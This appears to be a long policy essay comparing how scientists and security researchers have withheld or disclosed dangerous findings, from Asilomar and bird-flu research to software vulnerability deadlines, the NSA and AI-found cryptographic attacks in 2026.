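In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and insert it into bacteria, which then copied it. They worried that they might accidentally create a new disease. Unlike the danger Szilard feared, this one came from doing the experiment, whether or not anyone published it. The researchers and their neighbours were the most exposed, so each laboratory had its own reason to be careful.

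On 26 July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how the letter asked researchers everywhere to voluntarily stop two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already carry, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. The letter also advised caution about joining animal DNA to plasmids, and called for a meeting. Nobody had the power to enforce the pause, but by most accounts researchers observed it for the seven months until the meeting.

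About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24 February 1975. They were mostly American scientists, but 16 were journalists, according to *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025). Working groups had already assessed the hazards of plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms. The lawyer Alexander Capron, who attended, told Michigan Public (2025) that participants were mostly excited about doing the work. Lawyers warned them that if they did not regulate themselves, others would.

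After four days, participants at the meeting replaced the pause with graded precautions. Most experiments could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated risk. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, or biological, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Participants agreed to defer the most dangerous experiments.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, prohibited some experiments, and made compliance a condition of NIH grants. The guidelines replaced a voluntary pause with rules that grant holders could lose funding for breaking, but they did not bind companies that used their own money. The NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. The original fears may have been exaggerated,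 but the precautions may also have prevented some accidents.

Critics object to what the meeting left out. GMWatch (2025), a site that campaigns against genetic modification, quotes the historian Charles Weiner as saying that Asilomar dealt with "the means, not the ends", excluding human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research. Another historian, Susan Wright, has argued that the organisers had to keep military, industrial and medical applications off the agenda because the meeting's purpose was to support voluntary controls that the NIH had already decided on. Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for stricter controls on research, quotes her on this in *spineless again*.

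The guest list is consistent with a narrow agenda. Berg seems to have chosen most of the participants personally, and Matthew Meselson was not among them. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* notes that this was odd, since Meselson was an expert in both bacterial genetics and biological warfare and had helped bring about President Nixon's 1969 decision to abandon American biological weapons. There is no record of why he was absent.

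If the Asilomar meeting had also had to settle military questions, it might not have agreed on anything in four days. Governments had also already agreed the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). But the Soviet Union was then secretly building a large weapons programme that breached the treaty and included genetic engineering. Laboratory safety rules would not have stopped the programme, though an open discussion could at least have alerted biologists to the possibility that genetic engineering would be used for weapons.

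Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that self-regulation by scientists may protect their autonomy for a while, but in the long run has made the public distrust them. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 invited a wider range of people and put biological weapons on the programme.

### The dispute over publishing bird flu research

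In 2011 biologists faced a question much closer to Szilard's. Two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had studied how H5N1 bird flu might become able to spread between mammals. They had already finished the experiments and submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, so the dispute was about what to publish.

The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could only advise, and the final decision was up to the authors and editors. Supporters of redaction feared misuse or an accident in a less careful laboratory. Opponents replied that countries monitoring bird flu needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in the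 virus.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work to allow time for discussion, and it lasted about a year. In February 2012 participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing in full after a delay. One obstacle to publishing with details omitted was that no system existed for giving those details to the health officials and scientists who needed them while keeping them from everyone else. Breit had been able to post manuscripts to a few physicists he knew, but flu researchers and health agencies were spread across the world.

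The board reversed its position at the end of March, after seeing revised papers and hearing new information about the risks and benefits. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad, and granted one in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

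US policy then shifted from papers to funding, so that officials could intervene before a dangerous result existed:

- In March 2012 the government told its agencies to review research they funded on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins.
- In October 2014 it stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals.
- In December 2017 it ended that halt and introduced a special review of such proposals.
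- In May 2024 it announced a broader policy, to take effect a year later.
- In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible in ways that could have serious consequences for society, and ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

### Conditions under which withholding works

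| | Nuclear fission, 1939–40 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Bird flu, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups involved | Two with the main measurement, a few others close behind | Many laboratories, with more joining | Two with results, a few dozen researchers in the wider field |
| Ease of repeating the work | Hard: it took a strong radioactive source and great skill | Fairly easy with ordinary laboratory equipment | Hard without trained staff and a specialised laboratory |
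| Who enforced restraint | Nobody in 1939; journal editors and Breit's committee in 1940 | Colleagues at first, then the NIH through its grants | Authors and editors at first, then US funding agencies |

Szilard's plan failed in 1939 even though it involved only a small number of groups, because the French did not trust the others to keep to it. A few companies train most frontier AI models, so an agreement to withhold a training method would need about as few participants. The companies would also share Joliot's worry about losing money to a competitor. Far more people can find software flaws, so a researcher who keeps quiet about one cannot assume that nobody else has found it.

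A country that wanted a bomb had to obtain the materials as well as repeat the research. Holloway explains that in August 1945 the Soviet Union had the physics and the stolen designs but did not know where it would get its uranium. By contrast, someone who has a working program for exploiting a software flaw needs little more than a computer. AI models fall in between, since they are hard to train but easy to copy. A training method simple enough to explain in a conversation is harder to keep secret than a model's weights.

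Enforcement looks weaker in computing. Breit succeeded partly because nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office, whereas computer scientists often post papers online themselves. The NIH's 1976 guidelines did not apply to companies that paid for their own research, and similar funding rules in computing would not either. Employers can forbid their staff to publish, but that leaves the decision to a company that may profit from either silence or publicity.

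A sudden silence can also alert a rival, as it did Flerov. A rival learns even more from an announcement that something is being withheld, and this applies to the cryptographic findings that AI companies were keeping back in December 2026. The announcement may still be necessary, because people cannot prepare for a danger they have not heard of. A researcher who worries only about losing credit can publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document, without revealing the content. The hash can later prove that the document existed on that date, much as Szilard's plan used the date a journal received a paper.

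Delay is most useful when someone can use the time to remove the danger. Physicists in 1940 could not make uranium safe. In computing, an AI company can let defenders use a new model before everyone else, and a software maker can often repair a flaw, although replacing a broken cipher worldwide may take years. If a repair takes a month, a few people have to keep quiet for only that month, whereas some physicists waited six years to publish.

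## How software vulnerabilities are reported

Security researchers routinely delay publishing their findings for a short time, which physicists in 1939 could not agree to do. Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a vulnerability tells the product's maker first, and tells the public only after a fix is released or a deadline passes. Once the fix is installed, people who know about the flaw can no longer exploit it on that system, and this works without a treaty. But the protection depends on a series of steps, and different people can delay each one.

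### From discovery to repair

1. Someone discovers the flaw. The process stops here if the finder keeps quiet, or sells the flaw to a broker or a government.
2. The finder reports it privately to the maker. Some makers have no confidential channel, or never answer. The finder can then turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which checks the report and tries to reach the maker itself, as CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains.
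3. The maker triages the report, deciding whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. A company may wrongly dismiss a report, and a small team may have too many to read.
4. Programmers write and test a fix. This can take months if the flaw is in a component that many other products share.
5. A numbering authority, often the maker itself, gives the flaw an identifier in the CVE catalogue, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The authority may be slow or refuse. The US government, which pays for the catalogue, nearly let the contract lapse in April 2025.
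6. The maker and the finder publish notices, ideally on an agreed date. The maker may press for more time, and a leak may force both to publish early.
7. Users install the fix. A hospital that can't easily switch its machines off may take a long time. Phone owners also have to wait for the manufacturer. Willis (2025), of Google's Project Zero, describes an "upstream patch gap", when a chip maker has finished a fix but the companies that use its chips have not yet passed it on.

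Triaging vulnerability reports takes a lot of work even in a well-run project. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer program that manufacturers build into phones, cars and televisions. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) described a team of seven experienced maintainers who received three or four reports a week and replied within an hour on average. Assessing a report could take several days, and only a small fraction described real vulnerabilities.

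### Secrecy, full disclosure and a compromise

The oldest norm is non-disclosure, under which the person who finds a flaw tells only the software's maker. Most attackers do not know about any particular flaw, and most users can do nothing about it until a fix exists, so a public notice might help attackers more than users. However, users suffer most of the harm from a slow repair, and a maker that nobody is watching has little reason to hurry. The US Defense Department's research agency set up CERT/CC in 1988, after a self-copying program crippled thousands of computers on the early internet. In its first years, CERT/CC generally waited for makers to fix flaws before publishing anything about them.

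Researchers who lost patience with this turned to full disclosure. On the Bugtraq mailing list, which began in 1993, they published complete details of flaws immediately. They assumed that skilled attackers already knew about a flaw, so secrecy mainly kept users ignorant. Informed users could switch off the affected feature, and public embarrassment would make the maker fix the flaw faster. But many users can't switch the feature off, and full disclosure also helps attackers who would never have found the flaw themselves.

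In October 2000 CERT/CC (2000) told Bugtraq's readers that, as a compromise, it would publish every flaw reported to it 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a fix existed. It kept the right to move the date if, for example, attackers were already using the flaw or the fix required changing an established standard. Government Technology reported that Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, criticised the policy, saying attackers "don't need 45 days", but admitted that CERT/CC could not satisfy both camps. Elias Levy, who moderated Bugtraq, attributed the new policy to younger staff who had grown up with full disclosure. The 45-day rule is still in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

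People called this approach "responsible disclosure" until about 2010, when Microsoft began to promote the word "coordinated" instead. The older name implied that anyone who published sooner was irresponsible.

### Do deadlines speed up repairs?

Google's Project Zero, a team founded in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used products, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Google's researchers had previously let makers choose the publication date for more than a decade, according to Project Zero (2019). During that time, many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed.

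The team has often adjusted the rule. In 2015 it began allowing up to 14 extra days to a maker whose fix was nearly ready. From January 2020 it waited the full 90 days even if the maker finished early. Security Magazine reported that this was meant to encourage thorough repairs as well as quick ones. In 2021 the team changed to "90+30", under which it published 30 days after the fix if the maker had met the 90-day deadline, so that users had time to install it. In July 2025 it started announcing, about a week after each report, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, without giving technical details. Willis hoped that this would prompt companies further down the supply chain to ask for the fix.

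Software makers usually meet Project Zero's 90-day deadline for fixing flaws. Of the 1,927 flaws it reported between February 2015 and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 within the deadline and another 238 in the extra fortnight. Project Zero published the other 60 without a fix. One maker's response became 40 per cent faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

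These are Project Zero's own figures, and it had no comparison group. It also acknowledges that some makers put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other repairs. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) provides independent evidence. Using records from CERT/CC and a second database, it estimated that public disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. The study measured the effect of publication rather than the threat of it, but a maker that knows it will have to hurry after publication has good reason to start before.

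Deadlines could still harm users by making unfixed flaws public. Project Zero argued that turning one of its reports into a working attack took considerable skill, and that anyone with that skill could find other flaws to use. It has granted extensions only five times, covering ten entries in its records. One extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors that it kept private for 216 days.

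### What governments keep for themselves

A government that finds a zero-day can report it to protect everyone, including its own citizens, or keep it secret for espionage and war. In the United States, officials make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which an "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome. The government first wrote the process down in 2010 but did not publish a full charter until November 2017.

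Under the charter, an agency that learns of a zero-day submits it, with a recommendation on whether to report it, to a secretariat run by the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and those with a stake have five business days to accept or dispute the recommendation. Disputes they can't settle go to a review board that includes the departments of State, Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security, the military and the intelligence services. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and what the government would lose by reporting it. If the board can't reach consensus, it decides by majority vote. If it decides to keep a flaw, it must review that decision every year.

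Outsiders can't tell how well this process works. Agreements with foreign partners and some sensitive operations can exempt a flaw from it. The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its own review, but did not say how long it had used them first. According to a later official report, the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had held back in earlier years. The report does not include the number still withheld. Britain published a similar process in 2018, whereas Chinese rules from 2021 require product makers to tell the government about a flaw within two days.

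EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, is the best-known case of a government keeping a flaw secret and losing control of it. Former officials told The Washington Post that the agency had used the tool for more than five years. After someone stole it, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May the WannaCry ransomware, which the American and British governments attribute to North Korea, used it to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The attack disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts. In June NotPetya, which the same governments attribute to Russia, spread from Ukraine around the world, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

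Critics, including Microsoft, blamed the NSA for stockpiling the flaw. They had a point, since an earlier report would have given users years to install the fix, rather than the 59 days they had before WannaCry. But when WannaCry struck, the first six steps were complete, and most victims were organisations that had not finished the seventh. The striking fact for arms control is that two rivals of the United States used an American weapon against American allies within months of its publication.

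### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

The case for keeping a flaw secret is stronger if nobody else is likely to find it. Suppose someone else has a chance *q* of finding it each year. The chance that it stays unfound for *T* years is then (1 − *q*)^*T*, so the chance of rediscovery within that time is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*.

The RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 zero-days from a private group that developed exploits. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of a given stockpile. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public. If that annual rate held for 6.9 years, outsiders would find and disclose 1 − 0.943^6.9, or about 33 per cent, of the stockpile. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 flaws and concluded that a second party independently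 finds 15 to 20 per cent of them within a year. At 15 per cent a year, a second party would find about 67 per cent over the same period.

A government that keeps a flaw for 6.9 years will probably remain its only finder if the first estimate is right, but probably not if the second is. The estimates differ largely because the studies looked at different flaws. The RAND study used a collection of flaws that specialists had chosen for their usefulness, and it could count a rediscovery only if it became public. Herr and colleagues used records from the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the OpenSSL encryption library. Many researchers search these products for flaws, some for rewards, and duplicate reports are easy to see. The RAND figure is probably more accurate for an obscure flaw in a spy agency's collection, and the higher figure for a flaw in a popular browser.

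The assumption of a constant *q* is also wrong. On Android, Herr and colleagues found that rediscovery reached 20 per cent within 90 days but only a little over 21 per cent within 120, because the flaws that are easiest to find are rediscovered first. If half of all flaws had a *q* of 30 per cent and nobody could rediscover the other half, the average would still be 15 per cent in the first year, but the share found after 6.9 years would be about 46 per cent instead of 67. The RAND figures do not fit a constant rate either. At 5.7 per cent a year, a flaw would last about 17 years on average rather than 6.9, so either the chance of rediscovery rises with age or many of the flaws became known in other ways.

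The formula also leaves out theft, which is how the NSA lost EternalBlue. If thieves had an independent 2 per cent chance of stealing a flaw each year, the chance of losing exclusive control would rise from 33 to 42 per cent.

### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

All these estimates date from before AI models became good at finding flaws. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) reported that Project Zero was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year. On one academic test, language models found under 20 per cent of vulnerabilities at the beginning of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

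The fullest public record of what happens to large numbers of findings comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started on 7 April 2026 (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). The project gave about 50 partners access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to scan their own software. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. It keeps a public ledger of flaws that it has reported or plans to report. Each entry includes a cryptographic hash that people can later use to check the details.

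By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, including 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly, with a warning that some might be false alarms.

Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger that month and found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called this "a staggering failure". Anthropic's dashboard also counts fixes, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that its count includes those made by maintainers who never replied to the report. Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) gives the dashboard figure for late May, and Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts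 Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) gives the one for September.

| | May–June 2026 | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |
| Fixed, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |

The dashboard shows 208 more repairs in the two months after September, while the ledger shows 15, so the dashboard does not support VulnCheck's account that repairs had almost stopped. KIberblick points out that VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data. Neither count includes partners' repairs to their own products. Still, 629 repairs are only about 12 per cent of the reports sent. Some of the other reports were false alarms, but maintainers had to read them to find that out.

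Some projects could not keep up with the reports they received. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, curl was receiving about ten reports a day in October 2026, up from three or four a week a year earlier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that of 34 Anthropic reports Stenberg had assessed or published by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. Reports that overrate severity add to maintainers' work. Garrity found that, among flaws for which both ratings were available in September, Anthropic's model had rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3 per cent that way.

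Since 26 October, curl, an important open-source project, has required anyone who finds a flaw of low or medium severity to report it publicly, so that outsiders can help to assess and repair it. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the maintainers were overloaded, and called the change a survival strategy. Over 90 per cent of curl's recent reports were below high severity, so the project has gone back to full disclosure for nearly everything it receives.

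Large companies are coping better. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its number of new patches to keep growing for some time. The Next Web reported that Oracle had moved from quarterly to monthly fixes. Careful checking before a report goes out may help smaller projects. KIberblick, which runs a small AI-assisted search, says that it verifies every finding before reporting it and that maintainers have fixed the problems in 80 per cent of its 120 reports. But checking takes people's time, and Anthropic blames a shortage of that time for its own backlog.

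### Shorter deadlines

In November 2026 both Google and Anthropic decided that software makers had too much time. Silvanovich's reasons were that attackers are now more likely to find the same flaw during the wait, and that they can use AI to work out a flaw from its fix almost at once, so the 30 days allowed for installing the fix no longer protect anyone. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also reports that flaws are being rediscovered more often.

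| | Deadline in early December 2026 | Planned change |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | |
| Project Zero | 90 days, whether or not a fix exists | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others |

VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows 120 days before public disclosure, so there is no common standard. For flaws that attackers are already using, Project Zero and Anthropic wait seven days.

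Project Zero's new rule can at first delay the release of a flaw's details. Under the old "90+30" rule, details of a flaw that the maker fixed on day 47 came out on day 77. They now come out on day 90. From February they will come out on day 60, and from 2028 on day 30, which would be 17 days before the fix if the maker still took 47 days.

The rediscovery formula gives a rough idea of how much AI would have to raise the rediscovery rate, *q*, to justify a shorter wait. With *q* at 15 per cent a year, the chance of rediscovery during a 90-day wait is about 4 per cent. If *q* rose to about 39 per cent, a 30-day wait would carry the same risk. Neither Google nor Anthropic has given a figure for the new rate, but the ledger contains some evidence. Garrity found 18 flaws in it that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them. The number of entries marked as duplicates also rose from two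 to more than 1,600 between September and November, although some of these may be flaws that Anthropic's own scans found twice.

Software makers told Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while the makers were still improving their processes. They also warned that they might fix a minor flaw with a deadline before a serious flaw without one, and that some companies might give up on a deadline they could not meet. Project Zero phased in the change partly for these reasons. The objections apply more strongly to volunteers, because a deadline does not give them more time to work. Anthropic had failed to publish some serious flaws by its own 90-day deadline, and in November it gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

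Faster rediscovery also affects governments that stockpile flaws. A flaw that rivals will soon find is less useful to keep, which gives a government more reason to report it. But in a crisis, a government that expects a flaw to become unusable within weeks has a reason to use it before then. This kind of pressure to move first makes a capability destabilising.

Some flaws cannot be fixed within a 30-day deadline, however hard the maker works. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for software in critical infrastructure and for flaws in a shared technical standard, and Project Zero will still grant rare exceptions. A weakness in the mathematics of a cipher is even harder to fix, because no single maker can patch it.

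## Cryptography research and the US National Security Agency

Nobody can prove that the ciphers in everyday use are secure. RSA, one of the oldest systems still protecting internet traffic, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Multiplying 61 by 53 is easy, but finding those two primes from 3,233 is harder. When the primes are about 300 digits long, the best methods known for ordinary computers are too slow to be practical. A faster method may exist, and the main reason to doubt it is that many capable people have looked for one and failed.

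### Why cryptographers publish attacks

Cryptographers publish their designs and invite others to break them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chooses national standards this way, through open contests that last for years. Many candidates are eliminated. One of them, SIKE, was broken in an hour by an attack run on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). When researchers cannot break a full cipher, they also attack deliberately weakened versions to find out how much security margin the full cipher has.

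A programmer's mistake in implementing a cipher is an ordinary vulnerability, and the maker can fix it. If the mathematics is weak, every correct implementation is weak too. Longer keys sometimes restore the security margin but slow encryption down. Otherwise everyone has to move to a different cipher. A standards body has to agree on one, both ends of every connection have to support it, and manufacturers have to replace devices with the old cipher built into their chips.

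Moving to a new cipher doesn't protect messages already recorded. An intelligence agency can store encrypted traffic now and read it once it learns how to decrypt it. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an NSA press release of 2 December 2026 warning that adversaries are doing this.

A secret method of breaking a common cipher could let a government read a rival's orders, and perhaps forge them. Like a stockpiled zero-day, the method could be destabilising because it would stop working once the rival changed ciphers.

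The NSA protects American government systems and also reads foreign communications, so it has reasons both to welcome and to oppose the publication of attacks on cryptographic systems. Defenders can learn from a published attack what they need to replace, but publication can also make foreign communications harder to read, because foreign targets read the same journals.

### The first dispute, 1975–82

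Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all serious work on cryptography. In 1975, an NSA official told the National Science Foundation, which funds much American academic research, that only the NSA had the authority to fund cryptography research. The foundation could find no law giving the NSA that authority.

University researchers soon made discoveries that mattered to the agency. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised the RSA public-key system the following year.

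In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium with sessions on cryptography. He warned that presenting cryptography papers to foreigners, or sending them abroad, could break the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. These rules treated cryptographic equipment and technical data about it as munitions that needed an export licence. Meyer wrote as a private member of the institute, but journalists found that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate committee later accepted this.

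The letter had some effect even though nobody was prosecuted. The MIT group stopped posting copies of its paper for some months while lawyers considered the risk. At the symposium that October, Hellman presented the work of two of his students in their place, because Stanford's lawyer thought a professor would be easier to defend.

The government restricted George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, more directly. In April 1978, after applying for a patent on an encryption device, he received a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. This law lets the government forbid inventors to disclose their inventions, even if they have never held a security clearance, and Davida faced prison if he disobeyed. His university's chancellor protested publicly, and the government lifted the order within about two months.

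Admiral Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, looked for an arrangement that researchers would accept. The American Council on Education convened a group of academics, including Hellman and Davida, together with the agency's general counsel. The NSA had wanted a law to restrain publication. In February 1981 the group instead recommended a trial of voluntary prepublication review, in which an authority sees a paper before it appears and may ask for changes or silence:

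1. The NSA would tell researchers which subjects it wanted to see papers on.
2. Authors who were willing would send it their manuscripts.
3. The agency would reply promptly, and explain any request for a change or delay as far as secrecy allowed.
4. If an author disagreed, a committee of five would consider the dispute. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three from the council's nominees.
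5. The author could still publish, whatever the committee advised.

Davida dissented, arguing that the agency had not shown that open research did any harm, and that businesses and private citizens needed good cryptography as their records moved onto computers. He also thought that restraint would spread to related areas of mathematics and computer science, and would hold back American research while other countries advanced. Critics of the 2026 proposals make the same arguments.

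The voluntary review scheme depended on goodwill, and it gave the NSA an early look at some research without stopping much of it. Some researchers sent the agency their papers, and it seldom asked for changes. Researchers at MIT sent theirs to the NSA and to colleagues at the same time, so a request not to publish would have come too late. In 1989 the agency objected to a paper on fast ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the two students from the 1977 symposium, who now worked at Xerox. Xerox held the paper back, but a copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

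Inman suggested in January 1982 that other sciences should adopt something similar. A National Academy of Sciences panel disagreed that autumn, arguing that the country gained more security from the achievements of open research than it would from broad controls.

### Export controls in the 1990s

The next dispute was about encryption products. Strong encryption software still counted as a munition, so American companies typically sold foreign customers versions with 40-bit keys, which have 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible values. In 1997 a graduate student found such a key in three and a half hours using a network of university computers.

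Federal investigators spent three years considering whether to charge Philip Zimmermann, whose encryption program PGP had spread abroad, and dropped the case in 1996. That year, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who wanted to publish his own cipher, persuaded a federal judge that source code is speech. The government lifted most export controls on encryption in 2000. Many web servers continued to support the weak ciphers created to comply with those controls, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force the servers to use them.

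The government also tried to secure its own access to encrypted communications. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) recounts the history of the Clipper Chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993. The chip would have encrypted communications while government agencies held keys to decrypt them. Technology companies and security researchers opposed it, the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually abandoned it. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the NSA had secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating keys, which NIST then withdrew.

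Independent cryptanalysts helped expose the problems in both cases. Blaze had to take apart the government's design to find its flaw, and two Microsoft researchers had pointed out in 2007 that the key-generating standard could contain a back door. Because of these episodes, many cryptographers distrust a proposal that would let the NSA see their results first.

### An open publication in July 2026

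AI models became good enough at cryptanalysis in 2026 to reopen the dispute. On 28 July Anthropic published two attacks that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found. The first was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message). HAWK was a candidate in a NIST contest for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand any future quantum computer large enough to break RSA. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

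The model found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure that nobody had exploited. This reduced the expected work of recovering a key in the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would restore their strength. But larger keys would remove much of HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction.

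The second attack was on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher in which both parties share one key. The version attacked normally scrambles its input ten times, and the attack works only if it stops after seven. Even then, an attacker would need the encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages. At a trillion encryptions a second, collecting them would take more than a trillion years. The new attack is still 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one.

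Neither result endangered a system in use. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and companies. It then published full papers, with code for the HAWK attack. This is close to the coordinated disclosure that software researchers practise, except that HAWK needed no patch because nobody had deployed it.

The cost of finding the attacks matters more for arms control than the attacks themselves. Each took roughly $100,000 of computing, and the person supervising the HAWK work did not specialise in that branch of cryptography. Checking the results was harder, as two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES attack, though anyone could test the HAWK attack by running it. A rival with a comparable model would not need many cryptographers to find a weakness, but might need some to confirm that it was real.

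Anthropic wrote at the time that researchers should consider what to do if a model broke a cipher that people relied on. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that companies and officials had been discussing the matter privately since the summer.

### Release after a briefing

On 16 November Anthropic gave several cryptographers a set of results about lattices, the regular grids of points that a leading family of post-quantum systems depends on. It published the results on 30 November. The most important was a new quantum attack on structured lattices, which NIST's main post-quantum standards use. These lattices have extra algebraic regularity, which makes the systems built on them more efficient.

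Some of the cryptographers belonged to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Its 21 members, who include academics in the United States, Singapore, Germany, France and Switzerland, serve in a personal capacity. CIRG advises on how to disclose a break, communicate with the people affected, and plan for the failure of a cipher. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the group began amid online rumours of AI breakthroughs, when there was no public evidence of a practical break.

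CIRG's first assessment, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), explains why the attack was important in theory but harmless for the time being. The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, so the number of steps it needs grows much more slowly than an exponential attack's as *n*, one part of the problem, gets larger. In a simplified comparison, an exponential attack might take 2^*n* steps and a quasi-polynomial one *n*^log₂*n*. If *n* is 256, the exponential attack takes 2^256 steps and the quasi-polynomial one 2^64. Doubling *n* to 512 raises these to 2^512 and 2^81, so increasing *n* would give the defender little extra protection against the quasi-polynomial attack.

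The actual algorithm needs far more computation than this comparison suggests, because its exponent also depends on the number of structured components in the system. NIST's standards keep *n* at 256 and add components to increase security. Even for the smallest versions, CIRG estimated that the algorithm would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. Earlier attacks on the same standards need less computation but are also impractical.

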